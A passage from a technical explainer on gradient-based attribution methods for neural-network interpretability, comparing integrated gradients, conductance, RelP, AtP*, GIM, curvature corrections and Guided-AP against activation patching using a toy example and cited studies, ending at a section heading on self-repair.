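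The denoising estimates happen to be exact, because neither h1 nor h2 can exceed the cap alone. On the counterfactual input, all three activations are 0, so the sum is below the cap and the gradients are 1, 1 and 0.3. Multiplying these by the changes in activation from the counterfactual input gives 1, 0.4 and 0.3, which are the true denoising effects.

### Gradients as a filter

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used gradient times activation to search Llama 3.1 8B for groups of units that work together. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied every unit's activation at the last token by the gradient of the top prediction's log probability, and scored the unit by the size of the product. They kept the five highest-scoring units in each layer and looked for units that repeatedly appeared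 together.

They then tested the groups by ablation on new prompts. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing the group changed the prediction substantially, and keeping the group but removing almost all the other units left the prediction nearly the same. One group has six units, in six layers, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the output distribution by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. Those layers have 86,016 units in total. Keeping only the six, plus four others that score highly on many kinds of prompt, changed the distribution by 0.053.

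In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared this score with alternatives. Groups found with gradient times activation explained 9.94 per cent of prompts, against 6.31 per cent for the gradient alone and 2.72 per cent for activation alone. When they shuffled units between the gradient-times-activation groups, the shuffled groups still explained 2.91 per cent, so ranking units by activation alone was of almost no use for finding groups that explain prompts.

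The score also misses some units that matter. Other researchers had identified 28 units in one layer that take part in addition, using a different method. On addition prompts, only 17 of them were among the layer's 40 units with the highest average scores. On questions about weekdays, which use some of the same units, the top 40 included 14 of 15. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a unit doesn't matter, whereas an experimenter can check a high score by running the intervention.

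### Integrated gradients for hidden units

Gradient times activation fails for h1 because it uses the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan developed for a network's inputs, averages the slope along a path from a reference to the actual values. To apply it to a hidden layer, let F be the output score as a function of the layer's activations h₁, h₂, …, and let h′ be their reference values. All the units move together in a straight line as α goes from 0 to 1:

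h(α) = h′ + α(h − h′)

The attribution of unit j is its total change multiplied by its average slope along the way:

IGⱼ = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ dα

with the gradient taken at h(α). These attributions add up to the change in the score, a property known as completeness. The proof takes two steps:

1. By the chain rule, the score changes along the path at the rate dF/dα = Σⱼ (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∂F/∂hⱼ.
2. Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(h) − F(h′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

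The proof holds even with sharp corners, such as those of a ReLU, as long as the path crosses only finitely many of them and the score doesn't jump.

In the running example, the activations of h1, h2 and h3 along the path from zero are α, 0.4α and α. The sum h1 + h2 is therefore 1.4α, which reaches the cap at α = 1/1.4, or 0.714. The slope for both h1 and h2 is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so it averages 0.714. Multiplying this average by each unit's full activation gives h1 an attribution of 0.714 and h2 an attribution of 0.286. The slope for h3 is always 0.3, so its attribution is 0.3. The three attributions add up to 1.3, the full change in the score.

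Moving one unit at a time gives different numbers. Suppose h1 goes from 0 to 1 while h2 stays at 0.4. The sum reaches the cap when h1 is 0.6, and the score doesn't change after that, so the integral of the slope is 0.6. This equals the noising effect of h1, because integrating a slope along a path gives the difference in score between the two ends.

| Method | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
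| Gradient times activation, clean input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times activation, counterfactual input | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients, one unit moving | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, all units moving | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Only the last row is complete. However, 0.714 is h1's share of a joint change, not the effect of any single intervention on h1, and it depends on the assumption that the units all rise in proportion. Moving units one at a time gives a measurable effect, but it needs a separate path for every unit, so running the intervention directly takes less computation.

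In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over several steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. In the running example, ten equal steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give attributions of 0.7, 0.28 and 0.3, which total 1.28 instead of 1.3. Comparing the total with the known change in the score helps check whether there are enough steps, although errors in individual attributions can cancel.

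Completeness also requires a layer that all the information passes through. In a simple feedforward network, each layer's attributions sum to the whole change in the score, so adding attributions from two layers counts the change twice. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP block, so the attributions of one block's units don't sum to the whole change.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses a version of integrated gradients to rank hidden units in ESM-3, a protein language model, as it processes repeated sequences. The circuit for this task included most of the model's MLP blocks, but keeping about 3 per cent of the units in each of those blocks recovered most of the circuit's performance.

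### Conductance

The straight path through a hidden layer may contain combinations of activations that no input produces. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed, instead moves the network's input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value and lets the hidden units follow. The conductance of unit j is

∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα

where dhⱼ/dα is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as the input moves. The chain rule again makes the conductances of a layer add up to the change in the output. If the gradient ∂y/∂hⱼ stays constant along the path, conductance reduces to that gradient times the total change in activation, the attribution-patching formula.

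In the running example, the hidden units copy their inputs, so a straight path in the inputs produces a straight path in the units, and conductance gives the same 0.714, 0.286 and 0.3. Suppose instead that an earlier layer keeps h2 at zero until the input is 0.9 of the way along its path, then raises it steeply to 0.4. When the input is 0.92 of the way along, h1 is 0.92 and h2 is 0.08, so their sum reaches the cap. Their conductances are therefore 0.92 and 0.08. The path's endpoints are unchanged, but h1 gets more credit than before because it rises earlier than h2.

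Computing conductance takes one backward pass per step. At each step, the program multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step. Arora and colleagues point out that a popular variant, IG-inputs, instead averages the gradient over the whole path and multiplies by the total change in activation. The variant is a good approximation if the activation changes at a steady rate. In the example with a late-rising h2, it gives h2 an attribution of 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.368, and the three attributions add up to 1.588 instead of 1.3.

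### Contributions across an image classifier

Melander and colleagues applied conductance to groups of units in a method they call contribution decomposition, or CODEC. Using ten integration steps, they computed contributions to the top logit in ResNet-50 for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Because contributions are additive, the researchers could sum them over all positions in a channel to get one number per channel for each image. Processing the network's 16 blocks took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a single-gradient method.

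Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels in deeper layers. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly to the top label at some positions in an image tended to contribute equally strongly against it at others. In later layers, a channel's positive and negative contributions were much less correlated, and channels were more likely to contribute mainly in one direction. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect edges and textures that are correlated across the image, and that opposing contributions remove this redundancy, but they did not test this explanation.

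To find channels that act together, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The input was an image's positive channel contributions, and the code was the image's loadings on "modes", each a fixed set of non-negative weights on the channels. A threshold set most loadings to zero, so only a few modes described each image. The modes reconstructed the contributions with an average R² of 0.85. Because the modes are based only on positive contributions, they do not describe channels that work together to suppress a label.

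The training used no labels, but many modes corresponded to particular classes. Contribution modes were more strongly correlated with classes than individual channels were. Their correlations were also stronger than those of modes from an autoencoder trained on activations, especially in the middle layers.

Melander and colleagues then tested the modes by intervention. For each class, they found the most correlated mode and either removed the channels with the largest weights in it or kept only those channels. For the "black widow" class, removing 2 per cent of channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and hardly affected other classes. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognize black widows and little else. Across all classes, eliminating recognition of the target class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen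 from contribution modes than from activation modes.

The results were weaker in ViT-B, a transformer for images, where removing a whole MLP block lowered performance by only about 10 per cent. Activation can also be misleading. In the deeper half of the network, removing the residual-stream dimensions most active for a class harmed other classes more than that class. Contribution modes did not have this problem. These tests show that including gradients improves on activations alone, but they do not show whether ten integration steps work better than one gradient.

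### Contributions of paths

A unit's contribution is a net figure, so it can be close to zero because the unit has little influence or because its influences cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, separate these cases by assigning contributions to paths. A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to the output. Its contribution is

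∫₀¹ ∂y/∂h_L × … × ∂h₂/∂h₁ × ∂h₁/∂x × dx/dα dα

where x is the input on the path and h₁ to h_L are its hidden units. Expanding the chain rule in full gives one such term for every path, so the paths together account for the whole change in the output. Adding up all the paths through a hidden unit gives the unit's conductance, and adding up all the paths from an input gives its integrated gradient.

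In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, Liu and colleagues examined a first-layer unit that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3". The unit connects to that logit through 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes across the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions along these routes were both large, but they nearly cancelled. They were about as large as the contributions along the unit's routes to the logits for "8" and "9", where the net contributions were substantial.

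A change that blocks such a unit's negative routes would leave the positive ones unopposed, even though the unit looks dispensable. Liu and colleagues chose the unit because it was active and had little net effect, so the example shows that such cancellation occurs, not how common it is. Some later units with small net contributions had strong routes that cancelled, while others had only weak routes.

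The cancellation persisted when the baseline was a grey, white or average image instead of a black one, and the strongest paths were mostly the same. On a few images, almost all the contributions changed sign. On these images, the unit's activation was between its values on the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline and fell from the other.

A deep network has too many paths to list. One with 12 hidden layers of 128 units and 784 inputs has about 10²⁸. Liu and colleagues find the strongest paths with a branch-and-bound search, which builds paths one unit at a time. For each partial path, the search calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that begins with it, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path's contribution exceeds every remaining limit, no unexamined path can be stronger. In tests, the running time grew roughly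 in proportion to the number of paths requested, but the search isn't guaranteed to be fast on every network.

Accurate path contributions can also require many integration steps. The digit classifier needed 64 steps. For one class of images in a vision transformer, the total contribution differed from the true change by 1.8 per cent with 128 steps and by 0.2 per cent with 512.

### Relevance patching

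Relevance patching (RelP) aims for better accuracy than attribution patching at the same cost of two forward passes and one backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation but replace the ordinary gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. In practice, a program leaves the forward pass alone and treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass:

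| Operation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the divisor constant |
| Smooth activation functions | Hold constant the fraction of the input that passes through |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Gated products | Halve the gradient |

For example, the SiLU function in Llama multiplies its input z by σ(z), a fraction between 0 and 1. At z = −1.28, the function reaches its minimum of −0.28, so its slope is zero and gradient times input gives an attribution of zero. RelP instead uses σ(z), which is 0.22 at this point, as the slope. Multiplying it by −1.28 gives −0.28, exactly the difference between the function's values at z and at zero. In effect, RelP replaces the local slope with the average slope between zero and z, which integrated gradients would need several steps to estimate.

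The rule for gated products prevents double counting. Many newer models, including Llama, compute a hidden unit's activation by multiplying two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, the product is 6, and gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. The rule halves the gradient, so each factor gets 3. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the attributions are complete without integration. The proof assumes a reference of zero and layers that add no constants, as in Llama.

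RelP gives the same estimates as gradient times activation in the running example (0, 0 and 0.3). A ReLU lets through either all of its input or none of it, so holding that fraction constant leaves the gradient unchanged. The missing 1 comes from the constant in y = 1 − r + 0.3 h3, which RelP doesn't assign to any unit.

Holding attention weights constant also makes RelP miss any effect a unit has by changing those weights. In the IOI task, this includes much of the effect of the S-Inhibition heads, which work largely by changing where the Name Mover heads attend. Other corrections, such as AtP* and GIM, change the gradient calculation at particular points where it is known to fail.

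Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight language models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention. These figures concern the total effect of a whole block's output, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for individual hidden units.

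Arora and colleagues tested RelP on individual units in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the units on 300 pairs of subject–verb agreement prompts and evaluated the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. Removing the circuit of about 200 units chosen by this ranking eliminated nearly all of the agreement score. Integrated gradients needed more units to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used only one. With integrated gradients, scoring the hidden units gave circuits about 100 times smaller than scoring the numbers in the MLP blocks' outputs, which each mix contributions from many units.

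*ADAG* (2026) also uses RelP to trace connections between units. It estimates how much of one unit's activation came from an earlier unit, holding the MLP blocks between them fixed so that only the direct connection counts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to score every MLP unit for subject–verb agreement but treats the results as a "hypothesis generator", so determining whether a unit matters still requires interventions.

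Arora and colleagues ran such an intervention on a single unit. They used RelP to analyze how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One unit in layer 23 had the highest score in a group associated with naming capitals. They multiplied this unit's activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

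## Finding and correcting errors in gradient estimates

Experimenters are unlikely to notice a gradient estimate that is too low, because they mostly run interventions on high-scoring units. In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, attribution patching on the clean input misses the whole effect of h1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) traced such misses in language models to two main causes, saturation and cancellation. Their method, AtP*, is attribution patching with a fix for each.

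### Saturation in attention

Saturation makes a gradient estimate miss an effect when the clean activation is on a flat part of a curve and the counterfactual activation is not. In the running example, the cap causes this error for h1. In a transformer, saturation often occurs in the softmax function, which turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Each score is the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from a position that the head can read.

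Suppose an attention head can read only two positions, and the first position's score is 4 higher than the second's. The first position then gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. If patching the query removes this difference, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.482. But the slope of the weight with respect to the score difference is 0.0177 at the starting point, so the straight-line estimate of the drop is 4 × 0.0177 = 0.071.

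AtP* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. In the example, it multiplies the exact drop of 0.482 by the gradient of the output score with respect to the attention weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia-12B, the largest in a family of open research models, with a pair of prompts about cities and countries. Most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax.

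### Effects that cancel

A unit can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

The second fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.0025. GradDrop divides the total by 11, one less than the number of layers, which gives 0.093. This is higher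 than the true effect of 0.05, but the experimenter is no longer likely to overlook the unit. Because the score has no sign, it is only useful for deciding which units to test.

GradDrop's extra backward passes help less when results are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the softmax fix for attention when studying a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax fix, with plain attribution patching for hidden units.

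### Softmax redistribution

The gradient for an attention score can also be close to zero because changing that score alone really has almost no effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. Their attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the attention head outputs 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

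Let sₖ be the weight on position k, and gₖ the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score of position j is then

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

This vanishes if gₖ is the same for every position with a substantial weight. Edin and colleagues used fixed thresholds to identify such cases and found them in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

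Activation patching misses these scores too, so the problem is an interaction between scores rather than an error in the approximation. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, tries to estimate the effect of changing the interacting scores together. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves every score and makes the weights more even. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weight on the third position rises from 0.003 to 0.039, so the gradient reflects the difference between that position and the others. GIM also handles normalization and products much as RelP does, but it still lets gradients pass through the attention weights. It takes about as much computation as attribution patching.

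Edin and colleagues scored circuits by how much of a model's performance remained when they ablated everything outside the circuit, averaged over circuit sizes. GIM averaged 2.13 across models and tasks, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. GIM assumes that a change always affects all the interacting scores. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and models.

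### Correcting for curvature

AtP* and GIM correct particular operations inside the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead estimate the error from the shape of the output score as a whole. Let M(a) be the score when a component has activation a, and let δ be the change that patching makes to the activation. The measured effect, M(a + δ) − M(a), differs from the first-order estimate by

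E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. For a single hidden unit, it is one number, M″(a), and the first term is ½M″(a)δ². This term accounts for constant curvature, and the remainder Φ accounts for changes in curvature over the step δ. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6.

A program can compute the first term without building the whole matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ and differentiates the result, which gives Hδ, a Hessian-vector product (HVP). Adding ½δᵀHδ to the original estimate leaves only Φ as the error. Halving δ makes the bound on this error eight times smaller, but for large changes the correction can overshoot. The multi-step version therefore divides the change into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each. The bound on the total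 error becomes L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

The attention example, where the weight falls by 0.482, shows the difference on a smooth curve:

| Method | Estimated drop |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.071 |
| One-step correction | 0.207 |
| Four-step correction | 0.479 |

### Why ReLU breaks the assumption

The error bounds require the second derivative to exist and to change gradually along the path. Softmax and the smooth activation functions in most current language models meet this requirement. ReLU does not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a corner. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so measuring curvature at one point does not reveal a corner further along.

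On the clean input of the running example, both the gradient and the Hessian for h1 are zero, so the one-step correction still gives an effect of 0. The four-step version measures slopes of 0, 0, 1 and 1 at h1 = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so it estimates an effect of 0.5, while the true effect is 0.6. The Hessian is zero at all four points, so the second differentiation adds nothing, and the method reduces to integrated gradients with only h1 changing.

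With a single corner, the error here can be as large as one step, so its upper bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K instead of 1/K². Increasing K doesn't always reduce the error. Five steps give 0.4 because one of them starts exactly on the corner at h1 = 0.6, where standard software sets the slope of ReLU to 0.

### Screen, flag and fix

To identify unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

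R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

When this reliability score, R, is 0.1, the correction would change the estimate by a tenth. When R is 1, the correction would either double the estimate or cancel it. In the attention example, R is 1.9, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable.

The score can fail to detect errors in gradient estimates on a ReLU network. Suppose the running example had an extra term, 0.1 h1, in its output. The gradient estimate for h1 would then be 0.1, but the true effect would be 0.7. The Hessian would still be zero, so R would be 0, the value for a perfectly reliable estimate.

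Zhang and Wang tested how well R identifies estimates that are wrong by more than 50 per cent in Pythia-410M, which has smooth activation functions. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of these estimates, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. A high score is therefore a reason to check an estimate but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

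The full procedure runs attribution patching on every component, flags those with a high R and corrects only those. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang report that a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the full correction's benefit with 28 per cent of its computation. However, calculating R already requires δᵀHδ, the quantity that the one-step correction adds, so calculating R for every component already does the work of correcting them all. Flagging saves computation only when the correction is more computationally demanding, such as a multi-step correction or an actual intervention.

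### How much the corrections help

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates for attention heads with measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
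| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

The five-step correction removed 82 per cent of the error for IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, but less than 10 per cent for factual completion in the same model. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

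Integrated gradients along a single head's path should converge to the measured effect with enough steps. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, its error was 18.5 per cent with 35 steps, slightly higher than with ten. Part of the remaining error therefore probably comes from something other than curvature along the path, and neither method can correct that part.

A correction can change which heads an experimenter finds. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 helps detect the repeated name in IOI and has the seventh-largest measured effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all 144 heads, however, the correction hardly changed how well the estimated ranking matched the measured one.

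GIM's estimates for single heads were less accurate than attribution patching's in 12 of 13 combinations. This is consistent with its good results on circuits, since GIM is designed to estimate joint effects. The comparison also depends on the test. In a separate experiment with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, while AtP* reduced it to 2.9 per cent and the one-step correction reduced it to 1.0 per cent.

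### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the output score was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750 per cent.

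This comparison leaves out a factor. If a unit computes a = f(z) from its input z, and M is the output score as a function of a, the chain rule gives the score's second derivative with respect to z as

M″(a) × f′(z)² + M′(a) × f″(z)

The first term is the downstream curvature, and the second is the local curvature, f″(z), multiplied by M′(a), the unit's influence on the score. Correlating the sum with f″(z) alone ignores M′(a), which varies from unit to unit, so a weak correlation doesn't show that the second term is small.

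Zhang and Wang's own results suggest that for hidden units the local term matters most. Patching a unit's input z has the same effect as patching its activation a. The estimates differ, however, because an estimate based on z also treats the activation function as a straight line. These are the median errors, in per cent:

| Model | Based on z | Based on z, corrected | Based on a | Based on a, corrected |
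|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Estimates based on the activation had much smaller errors, even though all of the downstream curvature remains. They were also more accurate than the corrected estimates based on z, and they need no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues use activations for this reason. The reported improvements of 56 to 67 per cent for hidden units therefore apply to estimates that an experimenter can avoid by using activations. The correction is more useful for attention heads, reducing median error by 72 to 90 per cent.

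### Learning from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses interventions instead of second derivatives. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on different units often having similar errors. In about half of the cases examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign.

For a single prompt, they allow 256 exact measurements in each layer:

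1. Sort the units by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and measure eight random units from each.
2. Find the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every unit that remains unmeasured.
3. Spend the other 192 measurements on the units with the largest estimates, and replace those estimates with the measured effects.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, the median would be 0.03. The mean would be 0.206, and adding it to each estimate would make four of the five worse.

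Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same run time to measure only the units with the largest estimates. Across three of Gemma-2-9B's layers, each with 14,336 hidden units, Guided-AP's average error was 17 per cent lower on IOI, 20 per cent lower on subject–verb agreement and 26 per cent lower on factual completion. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten units with the largest effects, so the improvement is mostly in the estimates for units with smaller effects.

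On a subset of the same prompts, they also timed other methods. Errors here are percentages of the total size of all the effects, and times are in seconds per layer:

| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 | 1.83 | 0.3 |
| Measuring the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.6 | 1.73 | 1.3 |
| AtP* plus 256 measurements | 1.29 | 3.5 | 1.72 | 2.7 |
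| One-step correction of 256 units | 1.32 | 18.7 | 1.76 | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 units | 1.31 | 169.2 | 1.76 | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| Measuring every unit | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

Attribution patching was already accurate to within 2 per cent, so the error that Guided-AP reduces is small. Correcting 256 units with the five-step method took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. In another test on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because the program ran the measurements in batches and the products one at a time.

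Zhang and Wang report much shorter runtimes. Their method takes 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components in Pythia-410M, while attribution patching takes 0.8 seconds. They describe using one Hessian-vector product in which all the components move together. For component i, this product gives δᵢ × Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes interactions with every other component j, but the error from patching component i alone depends only on its own curvature term, Hᵢᵢδᵢ². In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined interaction terms were a median of 77 times as large as a head's own curvature term. Separating the interactions from the curvature term exactly requires one product for each component.

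### When learned corrections mislead

Guided-AP's correction depends on a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the median error from the units with the largest estimates and applying it to the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, the resulting error was nearly twice as large as with no correction for IOI, and 80 per cent larger for subject–verb agreement.

A second version of Guided-AP corrects the estimate of each component's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, covering fewer than a fifth of the attention heads. They then added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact measurements on the new prompts.

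On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52 per cent. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 helps, but one of 0.25 or −0.01 makes the estimate worse. Guided-AP had measured heads with large estimates, and Zhang and colleagues think the errors on those heads may have differed from the average.

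Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that calibration would start to save computation after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, measuring the largest estimates was better in every setting.

### Choosing a method

For models with at least eight billion parameters, Zhang and Wang recommend the one-step correction, because they estimate that integrated gradients for each head would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. But measuring a head exactly by intervention takes only one forward pass, so measuring any component that matters to a conclusion is usually faster and more accurate than correcting its estimate. The faster corrections are most useful for deciding which components to measure, and a random check of the rest can test for missed units.

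| Method | Cost beyond attribution patching | What it corrects | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | None | Nothing | First ranking of hidden units, using their activations |
| AtP*, softmax fix | Less than two forward passes | Saturated attention | Ranking queries and keys |
| AtP*, GradDrop | One backward pass per layer | Misses caused by cancellation | A single prompt where missing a unit would be costly |
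| GIM | Almost none | Scores hidden by softmax redistribution | Finding circuits, where joint effects matter |
| One-step HVP | One product per component, or one shared product that mixes in interactions | Moderate curvature in smooth networks | Ranking attention heads when interventions are impractical |
| Multi-step HVP | 2K backward passes per component | Stronger curvature in smooth networks | Rarely, since an exact measurement takes one forward pass |
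| Guided-AP, one prompt | 256 interventions per layer in the tests | Errors that many units share | Estimating every unit in a layer |
| Guided-AP, many prompts | 1,600 interventions in the tests | Errors that recur across prompts | Average effects over thousands of similar prompts |
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component | All approximation error | Confirming any effect that a conclusion depends on |

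## Units that compensate for or depend on one another

Even exact measurements of single units don't show what happens when several units change together. In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, ablating h1 lowers the score by 0.6 and ablating h2 has no effect, but ablating both lowers it by 1.0. Once h1 is gone, h2 is no longer redundant and contributes its full 0.4.

### Splitting a joint effect

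Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set of components splits exactly into single effects and interactions. Let Y(R) be the output score after an experimenter ablates the components in R and lets all the others respond normally. For any set C,

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(i) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers each component i in C. The second covers every subset T of C with at least two members. The cross-interaction xINT(T) adds up the scores for all subsets R of T, with alternating signs:

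xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × Y(R)

The interaction between components i and j is Y(i) + Y(j) − Y(∅) − Y(i, j). For h1 and h2, it is 0.7 + 1.3 − 1.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. Every interaction that includes h3 is zero, because h3 is simply added. The single effects of 0.6, 0 and 0.3 and the one nonzero interaction, 0.4, add up to the whole score of 1.3.

In the full sum, the score for every set between the empty set and C appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so these scores cancel and leave Y(∅) − Y(C). The proof holds for any function, so the theorem doesn't show that interactions are large in a particular network.

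A set of k components has k single effects and 2ᵏ − k − 1 possible interactions, so three units have four possible interactions. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million, of which 325 are between pairs. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

The cross-interaction of a pair is the amount by which either component's effect grows when the other is removed. It is positive when the two can replace each other, like h1 and h2. It is negative when they work in series, because removing both does no more damage than removing one. In the IOI task, the S-Inhibition heads depend on nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative cross-interaction in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of these nine.

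### When removing more heads does less damage

The same researchers ablated large groups of heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using activations from prompts with three unrelated names:

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52.

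Replacing all the heads stops any information about the two names from reaching the last position, which should leave the score near zero. Replacing only the circuit makes the score negative, because the remaining heads then push the output towards the wrong name. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of a group's importance, since it would rank the circuit's 26 heads above the full set of heads that includes them.

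### First reports of self-repair

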